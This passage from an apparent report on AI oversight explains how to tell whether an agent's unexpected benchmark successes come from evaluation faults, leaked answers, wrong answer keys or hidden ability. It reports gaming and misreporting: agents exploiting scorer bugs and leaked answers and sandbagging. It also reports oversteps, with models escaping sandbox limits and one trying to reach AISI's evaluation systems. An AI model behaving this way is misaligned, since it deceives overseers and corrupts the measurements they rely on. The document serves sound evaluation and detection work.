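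A fault that every group exploits equally does not stand out. If all 15 models had read the history as often as MiniMax-M2.5 did, the differences in that part of the map would have been close to zero. The overseer can sometimes avoid this by choosing another comparison, such as the same agent on a different benchmark. A fault that appears in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster either. If only six solves are surprising, the overseer would save time by reading all six trajectories and using Hodoscope for the thousands of ordinary ones. A cluster may also be harmless, since models differ in how they debug.

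### Repairing the fault and scoring again

A trajectory may show that an agent opened an answer file, but not whether it needed the file to solve the task. The decisive test is to remove the suspected fault, change nothing else and score the agent again. If the fault is in the scorer, the overseer can rescore the saved files. If the answers leaked or the agent had an extra resource, the agent has to attempt the tasks again, because the saved files already contain whatever it copied.

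The repair can break the task. Deleting a project's history, for example, might also delete something an honest solution needs, and then every agent would fail. The overseer should therefore check that a known correct solution still passes. It also helps to rerun the agent on some unrepaired copies, since its score may vary between runs even without the repair.

If the agent's score on the repaired tasks falls to the forecast level, the fault explains the surprising result. In the example, that would mean at most one solve, which would happen less than 1 per cent of the time if the agent's success rate were still 0.3. The original forecast can then stand for the tasks as their designers intended them, though the agent may have needed a separate skill to find the fault.

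A partial fall is harder to interpret. Suppose the agent now solves three tasks. That would still be very unlikely at a success rate of 0.02, so the repaired fault is not the whole explanation. But an agent with an unchanged rate of 0.3 would solve three or fewer about 11 per cent of the time, so the repair may have made no difference. More runs would help. If five independent batches gave 15 solves in 100 attempts, the rate would almost certainly have fallen from 0.3 but would still be far above 0.02. The remaining solves would then come from real ability or from another fault.

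The size of the fall in an agent's score after a repair also doesn't show how often the agent used the fault. An agent may copy six answers because copying is quick, but be able to solve three of those tasks without help, so its score would fall by only three tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex still scored 50 per cent on the repaired Commit0, the highest of the five models, so most of its success did not depend on the leak.

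If the score does not fall, the agent did not depend on the fault, even if the agent used it. Real ability becomes more plausible, but the overseer should first check that the repair worked. The answers may have been in two places, and the new trajectories might show the agent using the other copy. A different fault could also be responsible, so the overseer should return to the list of rebuttals.

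### Speedups that came from the evaluation

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels by generating many versions and improving the best ones. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports the company's claim that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a standard software library for machine learning. The accompanying paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), reports that the kernels matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and speedups of at least 50 times on some operations.

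Within days, outsiders could not verify the speedups, and the company issued a correction. It said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana AI apologised and said it had strengthened the evaluation. *Kevin* (2025) describes a bug in KernelBench, the benchmark Sakana AI used, that fits this account. The scorer ran the reference program first, and the new kernel then received the same piece of memory for its own output. The correct answer was still there, so a kernel that calculated only part of it could pass. Before the announcement, Sakana AI had caught the system reusing PyTorch's results and thrown out the affected tests, but some of the remaining results still relied on the memory exploit.

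The company's researchers later ran a new version of the system on 200 of the tasks. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report an average speedup of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when they left out the tasks they considered compromised, over 40 per cent of the set. Some of these had outputs that barely changed with the input, so a kernel could skip most of the work. In one, the final step always gave the same result, and a kernel that just wrote in that constant achieved a speedup of 124. Others compared the kernel with a needlessly slow reference. A kernel for multiplying by a diagonal matrix was 51 times faster than PyTorch code that missed an obvious shortcut. Kernels like these can give correct answers, so the tasks themselves need repair, because a better correctness check would not expose the problem.

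A separate test of the original system shows that rescoring old outputs and rerunning the system can give different results. *EvoEngineer* (2025) took the kernels that Sakana AI had released for one set of tasks and measured them again. The median speedup fell from 1.13 to 0.82, which is slower than PyTorch, and the number of tasks with a speedup fell from 63 to 22. *EvoEngineer* then ran its own implementation of the system with the exploit removed. The median was 1.10, and 49 tasks showed a speedup. Many of the released kernels were poor, but the method could produce good ones once the exploit was removed, so an overseer who had only rescored the old kernels would have underestimated it.

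Physical limits can show that some results are false before anyone finds the exploit. If a kernel has to read 4 gigabytes from memory and the chip can read 2,000 gigabytes per second, the work takes at least 2 milliseconds. If the reported time is 0.1 milliseconds, either the time is wrong or the kernel skipped some of the reading. *SOL-ExecBench* compares kernels with hardware limits for this reason, and Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* includes guidance on judging whether a claimed speedup makes sense. Most coding tasks have no such limit, so an overseer cannot dismiss six solves as physically impossible.

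### When the answer key is wrong

Evaluation faults can also make an able agent look weak. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished research calculations that physicists had supplied with solutions. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold with web access, solved 49 of them. It first appeared to have solved fewer, because several of its correct answers disagreed with the physicists' solutions. The physicists then rechecked their work and found subtle errors in those solutions.

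The answers were numbers that are hard to guess, so the agent is unlikely to have matched the corrected solutions by luck. A review that starts from disagreements cannot reveal a mistake that the agent and the physicist both made. Chandra and colleagues also found two questions that did not specify a convention, so more than one answer was reasonable. Their scoring accepts the agents' choices, but a stricter scorer would have marked some correct answers as wrong.

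Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists examined 308 apparent errors by a language model on six benchmarks. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference solutions, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. In one case the grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key wrote the same quantity as √6P/18. These proportions do not apply to all wrong answers, because on four of the benchmarks the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and questions with a wrong key are especially likely to be among them.

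The corrected scores also need careful interpretation. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent after correction, but the physicists had removed 86 of the 202 questions as faulty. If the model had scored zero on those, removing them would alone have raised its score to about 82 per cent. CMT-Benchmark, a set of problems about the physics of materials, gives a better comparison because the physicists kept 49 of its 50 questions and repaired 29 of them. The model's score on it rose from 61.0 to 87.2 per cent.

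An overseer should therefore check the failures as well as the passes, including the earlier failures used to make the forecast. Suppose agents had always solved 30 per cent of tasks like the 20 in the example, but an overly strict scorer had rejected 14 of every 15 correct solutions. The measured success rate would have been 2 per cent. If someone then corrected the scorer without updating the forecast, the agent would pass about six of the next 20 tasks, even though it had not improved and the new scores were accurate.

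## Testing for capabilities that earlier measurements missed

An overly strict scorer is one of several reasons why a test can make an agent look weaker than it is. A genuine success shows that the agent can do a task, but a failure shows only that it did not do so on that occasion, with the tools, instructions and limits it had. A measured capability is therefore a lower bound, and the agent may already have had the ability behind the six solves when it was tested earlier.

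### Why tests miss abilities

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compares models in a basic scaffold with the best externally developed agents in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. On SWE-bench's software problems, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent in late 2024. Historically, even the newest model in a basic scaffold has not matched the previous generation's best agent. A forecast based on tests with a basic scaffold can therefore be far too low for the agent that people actually use.

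Too few attempts can also hide an ability. AISI normally runs each task 10 times per model, but an agent that succeeds one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of failing all 10. Too small a budget can hide an ability too, because an agent that runs out looks like one that lacks the ability. According to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), another AISI study, the model's performance was still improving at 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), the largest budget in the test.

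Test tasks may also differ from the agent's tasks in real use, where a person might answer its questions or point out a mistake, and the agent may deliberately underperform. AISI acknowledges that its results may generally underestimate the most that models can do.

The overseer should therefore compare the conditions of the surprising batch with those of the tests the forecast was based on. Suppose the agent had 200,000 tokens per task in the old tests and 5 million in the new batch. Rerunning the old tests with 5 million tokens would show whether the larger budget explains the difference.

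### What a real ability predicts

A hidden ability could explain any success, so ruling out the other explanations doesn't show that the agent has one. The hypothesis also has to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

The most basic prediction is that, once the known faults are fixed, the agent will also succeed on equally difficult tasks whose answers it cannot have seen in training or in its sandbox. The overseer also needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on this agent's results. Other agents' scores can provide one if the scorer was sound. AISI uses experts' estimates of how long a task would take a person.

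Tasks of the same difficulty are not always enough, because an undiscovered leak could affect the fresh tasks too. A range of difficulties is more informative. In the item response formula behind the monitor's forecasts, a rise in ability from a 0.02 success rate to 0.3 multiplies the odds of success by 21 on every task, easy or hard. Now suppose instead that the agent's ability has not changed, but it can find leaked answers to two in every seven tasks, whatever their difficulty. The two explanations predict different success rates:

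| Original forecast | If ability rose | If two in seven answers leaked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

On tasks like the original 20, the two explanations predict the same results. On 20 easier tasks with a forecast of 0.1, the overseer should expect about 14 solves from a more able agent and 7 from one with leaked answers. On the hardest tasks, the agent with leaked answers should solve more, because a leaked answer to a very hard task is as easy to copy as any other.

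This calculation assumes that one number describes the agent's ability at every task, but a real ability may be narrower. An agent that has mastered one software library might do well on tasks that use it and no better than before on the rest. The overseer can test for this pattern by giving the agent fresh tasks, some that use the library and some that don't.

An overseer can also test an agent by sharply cutting its token limit. An agent that works out its solutions will usually solve fewer tasks, and it should start failing the hard ones first. Copying takes a few steps however hard the task is, which is why MiniMax-M2.5 was so much faster on Commit0 before the repair.

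The trajectory should also contain a method that could have produced the answer. For example, the agent might guess the cause of a bug, run a test that contradicts the guess, and then make a second guess that takes the result into account. A correct solution that appears in full right after the agent opens an unrelated file is more suspicious. Since written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, the overseer might also change a detail of the task so that the old answer no longer works. An agent with a sound method should be able to adapt that method to the change.

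### Choosing each task in the light of the last

Good fresh tasks are expensive because experts may have to write them and grade the results. It would help to choose each task based on how the agent did on earlier ones. If the agent solves two database tasks, for example, the overseer might want to try more. But ordinary significance tests aren't valid if the overseer chooses tasks this way or stops as soon as the result looks convincing.

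In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) show how to do both with e-processes. They look for weak spots, which are groups of cases on which a system's average score falls below a threshold. Each group must make up at least a set share of all cases, such as 5 per cent. An auditor picks a group it suspects, draws a case from it at random, sees the score and updates a running likelihood ratio. A high ratio is evidence that a weak spot exists, even though the auditor chose where to look as it went.

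The same argument works in reverse for unexpected success. Let the hypothesis be that the agent's success rate is at most 0.02 on every kind of task the overseer might choose. As in the earlier running example, a solve multiplies the ratio by 15 and a failure multiplies it by 5/7. If the true success rate on the chosen kind of task is r, the average multiplier is:

15 × r + (5/7) × (1 − r) = 5/7 + (100/7) × r

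This equals 1 when r is 0.02 and is smaller when r is lower. If the hypothesis is true, the game is never favourable, whatever the overseer chooses next, so by Ville's inequality the ratio has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000.

The overseer should restart the ratio at 1, because the original batch attracted attention by being extreme. Three solves in the first six fresh tasks, or four in the first 15, would then raise it to at least 1,000. The overseer must choose each kind of task before seeing the result, draw the task at random from that kind, and count every result. The guarantee would no longer hold if the overseer left out a failure because the task "wasn't really suitable".

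Choosing the right kind of task makes the test much shorter. If the agent's true rate is 0.3, the ratio grows by a factor of about 1.8 per task on typical runs. If the overseer finds a kind of task on which the rate is 0.6, the factor is about 4.4, and the test needs fewer than half as many tasks.

But the overseer may need several attempts to find the right kind, and early failures reduce the ratio, which would be about 0.001 after 20 failures. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide the initial stake among bets that start at different times. A bet that starts at task 21 with one fortieth of the stake still has its full 0.025, because the earlier failures do not affect it.

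In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, an auditor given the location of the weak spot could confirm it with as few as 15 to 25 cases. Auditors that had to find the weak spot needed more cases, but they did much better than plans fixed in advance. Zhou and colleagues also audited a system that extracts social information from clinical notes, such as whether a patient has stable housing. The system's accuracy ranged from 58 to 100 per cent across categories, and the auditor learned to concentrate on the less accurate ones without access to the category labels.

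A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. In the simulations, audits that followed a fixed plan often passed a system that had a weak spot, because they seldom tested the right place. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing an audit can certify the whole system only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weak spot that exists. Similarly, if the agent fails 30 new database tasks, the overseer learns something about its ability to work with databases but very little about its ability in cryptography.

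### Results that anyone can check

Some outcomes are convincing no matter how the agent reached them. If an agent factorises a large number, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors, without reading the trajectory or trusting the company that ran the agent.

A case from October 2026 shows how much such a check can settle. Several widely used American standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the web's traffic, depend on "seed" numbers from the National Security Agency (NSA). Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains that the agency did not say where the seeds came from. The best available explanation was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made them by scrambling a joke sentence about deserving a raise. An Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning this theory (Faridi, *Anthropic's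 Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, 2026), and Claude solved it in under 30 minutes.

The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on the computer's clock. The generator produced 20-byte candidates, and a program tried them in order until one gave a valid curve. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing a separate program to check this. The seed for P-256, one of the most important curves, was the 1,842nd candidate from a generator started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

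The match cannot be a coincidence. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and the seeds for the five main curves all appear within the first 7,026 candidates of their sequences. That gives around 440 billion candidates to check. A seed has 160 bits, so the probability of an accidental match to any particular seed is about 3 in 10^37. Nobody could have adjusted the seeds to fit the answer, because they had been public since 2000.

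The check also rules out a false record and a faulty scorer. A leaked answer is very unlikely, since cryptographers had been looking for the origin of the seeds for years and Valsorda had offered a bounty for it. But the check does not show how much of the work Claude did, because the seeds would also match if employees had given it hints at every step. The monitor would need the trajectory to find that out. One success is also weak evidence of how often the model would solve such puzzles, especially as companies have little reason to announce their models' failures.

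Even a verified answer can be incomplete. Valsorda notes that the procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as the standards contain, and that nobody has convincingly explained why the others are missing.

### Looking for concealed capability

If the agent passes these tests, the overseer may want to know whether it had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues ran the most thorough trial of methods for detecting such underperformance, an auditing game at AISI. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless a password was present. The organisers used the password to confirm that these two models had the ability. A second team of three or four people had to identify the two models without knowing the password.

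The detectors classified only one of the five models correctly after 160 person-hours in which they could not train them. They suspected all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar, which was sandbagging, was fit for release. After another 80 person-hours in which they could train the models, they caught Cedar but still classified only two of the five correctly. The other sandbagging model, Oak, underperformed only on a set of computer-security tasks.

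| Method | Sandbagging models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar and some odd failures in Oak | Many false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Oak improved by 8 points, while Cedar improved little | Often improved as much |
| Reading internal activity for signs of deception | Strong signal for Cedar, none for Oak | Some false alarms |
| Training on one worked example of the same test | Recovered the full ability of both | Sometimes improved by 10 points or more |
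| Training on a different test | Helped with Cedar but not Oak | Sometimes improved too |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | No improvement | No improvement |

The single worked example gave the most encouraging result, although the detectors ran out of time to try it on Oak's security tasks. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, while unlocking Oak with its password had raised the score by only 13. Some of the gain must therefore have come from ordinary learning, so you can't tell from even a large improvement how much a model was hiding.

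The detectors wrongly suspected a model called Yew, which was a copy of a small, harmless model with extra layers that only made it look bigger. They expected higher scores from a model of that size, and put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95 per cent. An overseer surprised by an agent could make a similar mistake, because disappointing scores are weak evidence of concealment when the expectation may be wrong.

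Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own. The ten models they studied, five of them from a practice game, are also too few to estimate a detection rate.

*White Box Control at UK AISI*, by Bloom and Cooney, does give rates, though for models that researchers had instructed to underperform. In tests on security tasks, these instructions reduced a model's score from 46 to 26 per cent. A language model that read the transcripts distinguished sandbagging from honest runs with a score of 0.74, where guessing gives 0.5. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, scored 0.97 to 0.99. With one way of setting the alarm threshold, a probe caught 88 per cent of the sandbagging runs and flagged 2 per cent of the honest ones. But the tests included only 17 sandbagging runs, and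 the probes worked less well on models that had learned to underperform through training.

AISI also looked for real sandbagging in its records of 2,700 agent runs from early 2025. Its monitor flagged 12 runs, all of which proved to be false alarms. The same monitor had caught 84 per cent of sandbagging runs in a set of about 100 artificial transcripts. If it caught real cases as often, finding none would suggest that fewer than about 1 run in 750 contained sandbagging. But the models in the artificial cases had instructions to leave notes about what they were doing, so the monitor would probably miss a larger share of real cases. AISI accepts that models may have sandbagged in ways its monitors could not detect.

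Researchers can also recover hidden ability by editing a model's internal activity while it runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on password-locked models, this worked as well as further training and did not require correct answers to train on. An edit developed on one set of questions also worked on another. However, edits did not transfer between models instructed to underperform and models that had learned to in training, and an overseer doesn't know in advance which kind of concealment to look for, if any.

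### Telling concealment from a poor test

When a later test reveals an ability that earlier tests missed, the agent may have concealed it, or the earlier tests may have failed to elicit it. To tell which, the overseer needs evidence that the agent does worse specifically when it has a reason to.

*Propensities Please* (2026) tests a model on data-analysis questions in two forms, one plain and one with a warning that the test measures a dangerous capability and that high scorers will have it removed. A model that is hiding its ability should score lower with the warning. Weak tools or a small budget should reduce both scores about equally.

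Suppose the overseer randomly assigns the agent 100 fresh tasks with the warning and 100 without it, and the agent solves 10 with the warning and 30 without. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 experiments. The warning might also have lowered the score by distracting the agent or making it refuse, so the overseer should read the failures and include a third group of tasks with an equally long but harmless note. Equal scores would not prove honesty, since an agent might recognise the plain tasks as a test too.

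A multiple-choice score well below chance can be another clue that a model is hiding what it knows. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this idea from tests that psychologists use to identify patients who exaggerate their symptoms. Someone who knows nothing and guesses among four options will get about 25 of 100 questions right. The probability of getting 10 or fewer is about 1 in 7,300, so a score that low suggests that the person recognises the right answers and avoids them. Bloom and Cooney found scores well below chance in two models instructed to underperform. The small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* instead favoured particular answer positions, which is not evidence that they knew the answers. The method does not work for tasks like the 20 in the example, because an agent that cannot solve them already scores close to zero.

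An overseer with access to the model's internals can look for a change to them that improves performance only where the model is likely to be concealing ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* switched off the attention heads whose connections changed most during sandbagging. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between words. The model then showed more of its hidden ability, while its performance in the honest condition barely changed. A general improvement to the model would have raised performance in both conditions.

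An agent's written reasoning remains the most direct evidence that it hid a capability, as when o3 wrote that it would answer physics questions incorrectly. But if adding a missing tool lets the agent solve the old tests, and the old trajectories show it repeatedly trying to do what that tool does, poor elicitation is enough to explain the earlier failures.

### When exploiting the fault is the capability

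An agent that cheats on a test can still reveal an ability that nobody had measured. In tests of computer-security skills, AISI found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat, often without mentioning it in its reasoning. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Some models searched the web for answers, while others got round the sandbox's limits or attacked systems outside the task.

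CyberScoop quotes AISI's account of a test in which a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, and the attempt set off a security alert. The run showed that the model could get code running outside AISI's systems, and that it would try to break into the test's infrastructure when the permitted routes failed. It did not show whether the model could have solved the intended task.

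Repairing the fault and scoring the agent again corrects the estimate for the intended skill, but the overseer needs a separate estimate for the skill that the agent used instead. Reading a project's history adds little to that second estimate, because it takes one common command that most coding agents can run. Getting past a permission barrier to reach an answer file is more informative, particularly if other agents had the same opportunity. If the barrier had the same weakness in 200 earlier runs by other agents and none of them got through, their success rate was probably below about 1.5 per cent.

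Those agents may have noticed the weakness and left it alone, so the overseer should test ability and inclination separately. It can plant new weaknesses in sealed copies of the environment and tell the agent to look for them, to measure its ability. In other copies, it can set an ordinary task without mentioning the weaknesses and see whether the agent exploits them. An agent that finds 8 of 20 planted weaknesses when asked but exploits none of them unprompted poses a different problem from one that exploits all 8, even if neither solves more of the repaired coding tasks than the monitor originally expected.

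## Weighing the explanations against each other

An overseer can spend a week searching for leaked answers if they suspect a fault, or writing new tasks if they suspect a hidden ability. They should decide which to do first, and how far to trust the result, based on how probable each explanation is given that the surprise has happened.

### The odds that the monitor's model has failed

Laskey writes ε for the probability, before any results arrive, that a model's assumptions do not hold. Let P_in(x) be the probability of outcome x inside the model, when the assumptions hold, and P_out(x) its probability outside the model, when they do not. The overall probability of x is then a mixture:

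P(x) = (1 − ε) × P_in(x) + ε × P_out(x)

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each case after x has happened:

P(model has failed | x) = ε × P_out(x) / P(x)

P(model holds | x) = (1 − ε) × P_in(x) / P(x)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(x) and leaves the odds of failure:

odds of failure after x = ε/(1 − ε) × P_out(x)/P_in(x)

For six solves in 20, an overseer can use the straw model, which gives every count a probability of 1/21, as P_out. P_out is then about 25,000 times P_in, so an overseer who had put the chance of the model failing at only 1 in 25,000 would now have to raise it to about one half.

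A small ε makes the monitor's model a good approximation before the results arrive, but Laskey warns that the error need not stay small afterwards. With ε at 0.1, the odds that the model has failed are about 2,800 to 1 after the agent solves six tasks. The model's forecast of 0.02 for the next task should then get almost no weight.

The 1/21 is only a stand-in for P_out because, as Laskey notes, calculating P_out properly would mean building the rival model first. This stand-in is good enough to show that something is wrong, but it covers all the failures together, so it can't show which one occurred.

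### Splitting failure into its causes

The overseer can also assign a separate probability to each kind of failure. Suppose it has already confirmed the record, which leaves three explanations. Before the batch, it gave chance a probability of 0.90, an environment fault 0.08 and an unmeasured capability 0.02. It assumes that a capable agent would solve 30 per cent of the tasks. It does not know how many tasks a fault would affect, so it treats every success rate as equally likely, which again gives six solves a probability of 1/21.

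| Explanation | Prior | Probability of exactly 6 solves | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.90 | 0.0000019 | 0.0000017 | 0.0002 |
| Fault, unknown success rate | 0.08 | 0.048 | 0.00381 | 0.50 |
| Capability, success rate 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.00383 | 0.50 |

Chance started as the most probable explanation, but its probability is now 1 in 4,500, while the fault and the capability are equally probable. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. Here it is about 4 in favour of the capability over the fault, which happens to cancel the fault's fourfold lead in the priors.

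That factor of 4 is suspect because the rate of 0.3 is exactly the rate the agent achieved. An overseer who picked it after seeing the result has unfairly favoured the capability. If the overseer had committed beforehand to a rate of 0.1, the capability's posterior would be only 4 per cent. The fairest comparison treats the capability's rate as unknown too. Six solves are then equally likely under both explanations, and the posterior is about 80 per cent for the fault and 20 per cent for the capability. This is the same 4 to 1 ratio as before the batch, so the six solves don't favour either explanation.

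The priors also have to fit the overseer's records. If a failure had a 0.10 probability in every batch, about 69 batches in 1,000 would contain six or more solves. A prior of 0.10 might be reasonable for an agent with a new scaffold and no history, but not for one with thousands of uneventful batches on record. In the next table, the fault is still four times as probable as the capability, the capability rate is again 0.3, and only their total prior probability varies.

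| Prior probability that the model has failed | Posterior probability of chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.20 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.96 |

In a Bayesian calculation, the number of batches matters because a million uneventful ones are evidence that failures are very rare. If failures are rarer than two-in-a-million luck, then luck is the better explanation.

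### Reserving probability for something else

All three explanations may be wrong. For instance, the scaffold might have sent the tasks to a different language model that day. A catch-all entry, "something not on the list", reserves some probability for such cases. Laskey calls this probability, ε, small but gives no rule for its size, and no formula can supply one because the entry covers explanations nobody has thought of.

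Past investigations are the best guide to how probable the catch-all should be. Suppose an organisation has fully investigated 40 such surprises and traced four to causes that nobody had listed at the start. The catch-all should then have a probability of about 10 per cent after a surprise, which leaves 45 per cent each for the fault and the capability. If the overseer again treats all counts as equally likely under the catch-all, it can work backwards from the 10 per cent to a prior of about 0.018.

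The overseer must spread the catch-all's probability over all the possible results before seeing which one occurs. If it instead gave six solves a probability of 1 under the catch-all, on the grounds that an unknown cause could explain anything, the catch-all's posterior would rise from 10 to 70 per cent with the same prior of 0.018. The catch-all would then rank above two explanations that make predictions, even though it has no content.

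### A test that separates fault from capability

The original count can't distinguish between the two explanations, so the overseer needs a test whose result should differ depending on which is right. The obvious test is to fix the suspected fault and give the agent 20 new tasks of the same difficulty. The success rate should return to 0.02 if the fault explains the first batch, or stay at 0.3 if the agent has the ability.

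As in the running likelihood ratio, each solve multiplies the odds in favour of the capability by 15 and each failure multiplies them by 5/7. Replacing one failure with a solve therefore multiplies the odds by 15 / (5/7) = 21.

| Solves in 20 fresh tasks | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 840 to 1 for the fault |
| 1 | 40 to 1 for the fault |
| 2 | 1.9 to 1 for the fault |
| 3 | 11 to 1 for the capability |
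| 4 | 230 to 1 for the capability |
| 5 | 4,900 to 1 for the capability |

The result would be inconclusive only if there were exactly two solves. If the fault and the capability are equally likely beforehand, the chance of that is about 4 per cent.

The test also settles most disagreements about the earlier assumptions. Suppose an overseer gave the capability an unknown rate and so began the test at 80 to 20 in favour of the fault. Five solves would have a Bayes factor of about 3,600 for the capability, which would bring the odds to about 900 to 1 in its favour. No solves would have a Bayes factor of about 130 for the fault, which would bring the odds to about 500 to 1 in favour of the fault. Arguing at length about the priors would therefore be a poor use of time if the test is practical to run.

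The reliability of the test limits these ratios. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the repair did not work and the agent can still pass 30 per cent of the tasks by exploiting the fault. Five solves then favour the capability by about 98 to 1 instead of 4,900 to 1. Zero solves are even less reliable as evidence. If a capable agent has a 10 per cent chance of deliberately failing the whole batch, the Bayes factor for the fault drops from 840 to about 7. In either case, checking the repair or looking for signs of concealment would help much more than running more tasks.

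The catch-all becomes more probable when a result fits neither explanation. If the agent solved 15 of the 20 fresh tasks, the catch-all would be about 280 times as probable as a capability with a rate of 0.3. The agent may simply be much better than that rate implies, and the list of explanations needs an entry that allows for this.

### Dropping one belief and adopting another

Keeping several explanations in play takes effort, and people often settle on one until something shocks them out of it. Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, gives this habit a precise form, the Hypothesis Testing model. The decision-maker has several candidate beliefs, each of which assigns probabilities to events, and a second-order probability for each candidate. The rule has three steps:

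1. Adopt the candidate with the highest second-order probability, and set the others aside.
2. When news arrives, look up the probability that the adopted belief gave it. If this is above a fixed threshold, update the belief by Bayes' rule as usual.
3. Otherwise, drop the belief. Multiply each candidate's second-order probability by the probability it gave to the news, adopt the candidate with the highest product, and update that one.

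A working-paper version, Ortoleva (2010), gives the example of an investor who relies on one economic model until there is a financial crisis to which the model had assigned a very low probability. The investor then doubts the model itself and chooses a new one in light of the crisis.

In the 20-task example, the monitor first adopts chance, because 0.90 is the highest of the three priors. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000, the probability of six solves by chance is far below it, so the monitor compares the products in the first table, which are 0.0000017 for chance, 0.00381 for the fault and 0.00383 for the capability. The capability's product is the largest, by less than 1 per cent, so the monitor now behaves as if the agent certainly had the ability and ignores a fault that is almost as likely. If the fault's prior were 0.081 instead of 0.080, the monitor would ignore the capability instead.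 This is a bad way to make an important decision, because nobody can justify a prior to the third decimal place.

Ortoleva requires the second-order probabilities to produce a single winner, because if exact ties were allowed, the model could fit any behaviour and so would predict nothing. Ortoleva does allow near ties, and acknowledges that a standard Bayesian would average the candidates instead of choosing one. People might choose anyway for several reasons. For example, working out what a model predicts can take a lot of effort, and simpler theories sometimes predict better because they are less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

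Monitors would also waste resources by maintaining detailed models of every fault while their forecasts are working. But an overseer can use a threshold to decide when to consider other explanations, and then keep all the plausible ones. Ortoleva describes a version for cautious decision-makers, who adopt a set of beliefs and judge each action by the most pessimistic one. If that set included both the fault and the capability, the overseer would not have to choose arbitrarily between them.

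The overseer should apply the threshold to a summary, such as the number of solves. Every complete trajectory is improbable, so applying the threshold to whole trajectories would make the overseer drop its model after every run.

*Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) studies rules that change beliefs as little as the evidence allows, which might seem safer. After learning that some possibilities are false, the decision-maker moves to the closest belief that rules them out. The paper proves that these rules produce exactly the same behaviour as Ortoleva's model, but the result depends on how one measures closeness.

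Suppose the overseer learns for certain that chance is not the explanation, and wants to change its other probabilities as little as possible. Some measures of the distance between the old and new probabilities reproduce Bayes' rule, which keeps the fault four times as probable as the capability and gives 0.80 and 0.20. Straight-line distance instead divides the 0.90 that belonged to chance equally between the other two, giving 0.53 and 0.47. Each change is the smallest possible by its own measure, so the overseer needs another reason to choose between them.

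### Events with zero probability, or none at all

Six solves were very improbable under the monitor's model, but not impossible. Bayes' rule fails completely only when an event had a probability of exactly zero, because it then divides by zero. An overseer can easily be in this position. If its model of a sandbox includes no network connection, the model assigns zero probability to the agent downloading a web page.

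A conditional probability system deals with this by specifying in advance what to believe after every possible event, including those with zero probability. The beliefs have to fit together by the chain rule. If G is part of F, and F is part of E, then:

P(G | E) = P(G | F) × P(F | E)

Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021), in *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems*, prove that any conditional probability system amounts to an ordered list of fallback beliefs. The decision-maker uses the first belief on the list that gives the evidence any probability. For a coin toss, the first belief might allow only heads and tails, the second might cover landing on an edge, and the third might cover landing on a particular marked spot.

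For the downloaded page, the overseer's second belief might be that someone left the connection open, and its third that the agent broke out of the sandbox. But the list doesn't help with the six solves, because the monitor's model gave them a probability of two in a million. That is more than zero, so the overseer would never move on to the second belief.

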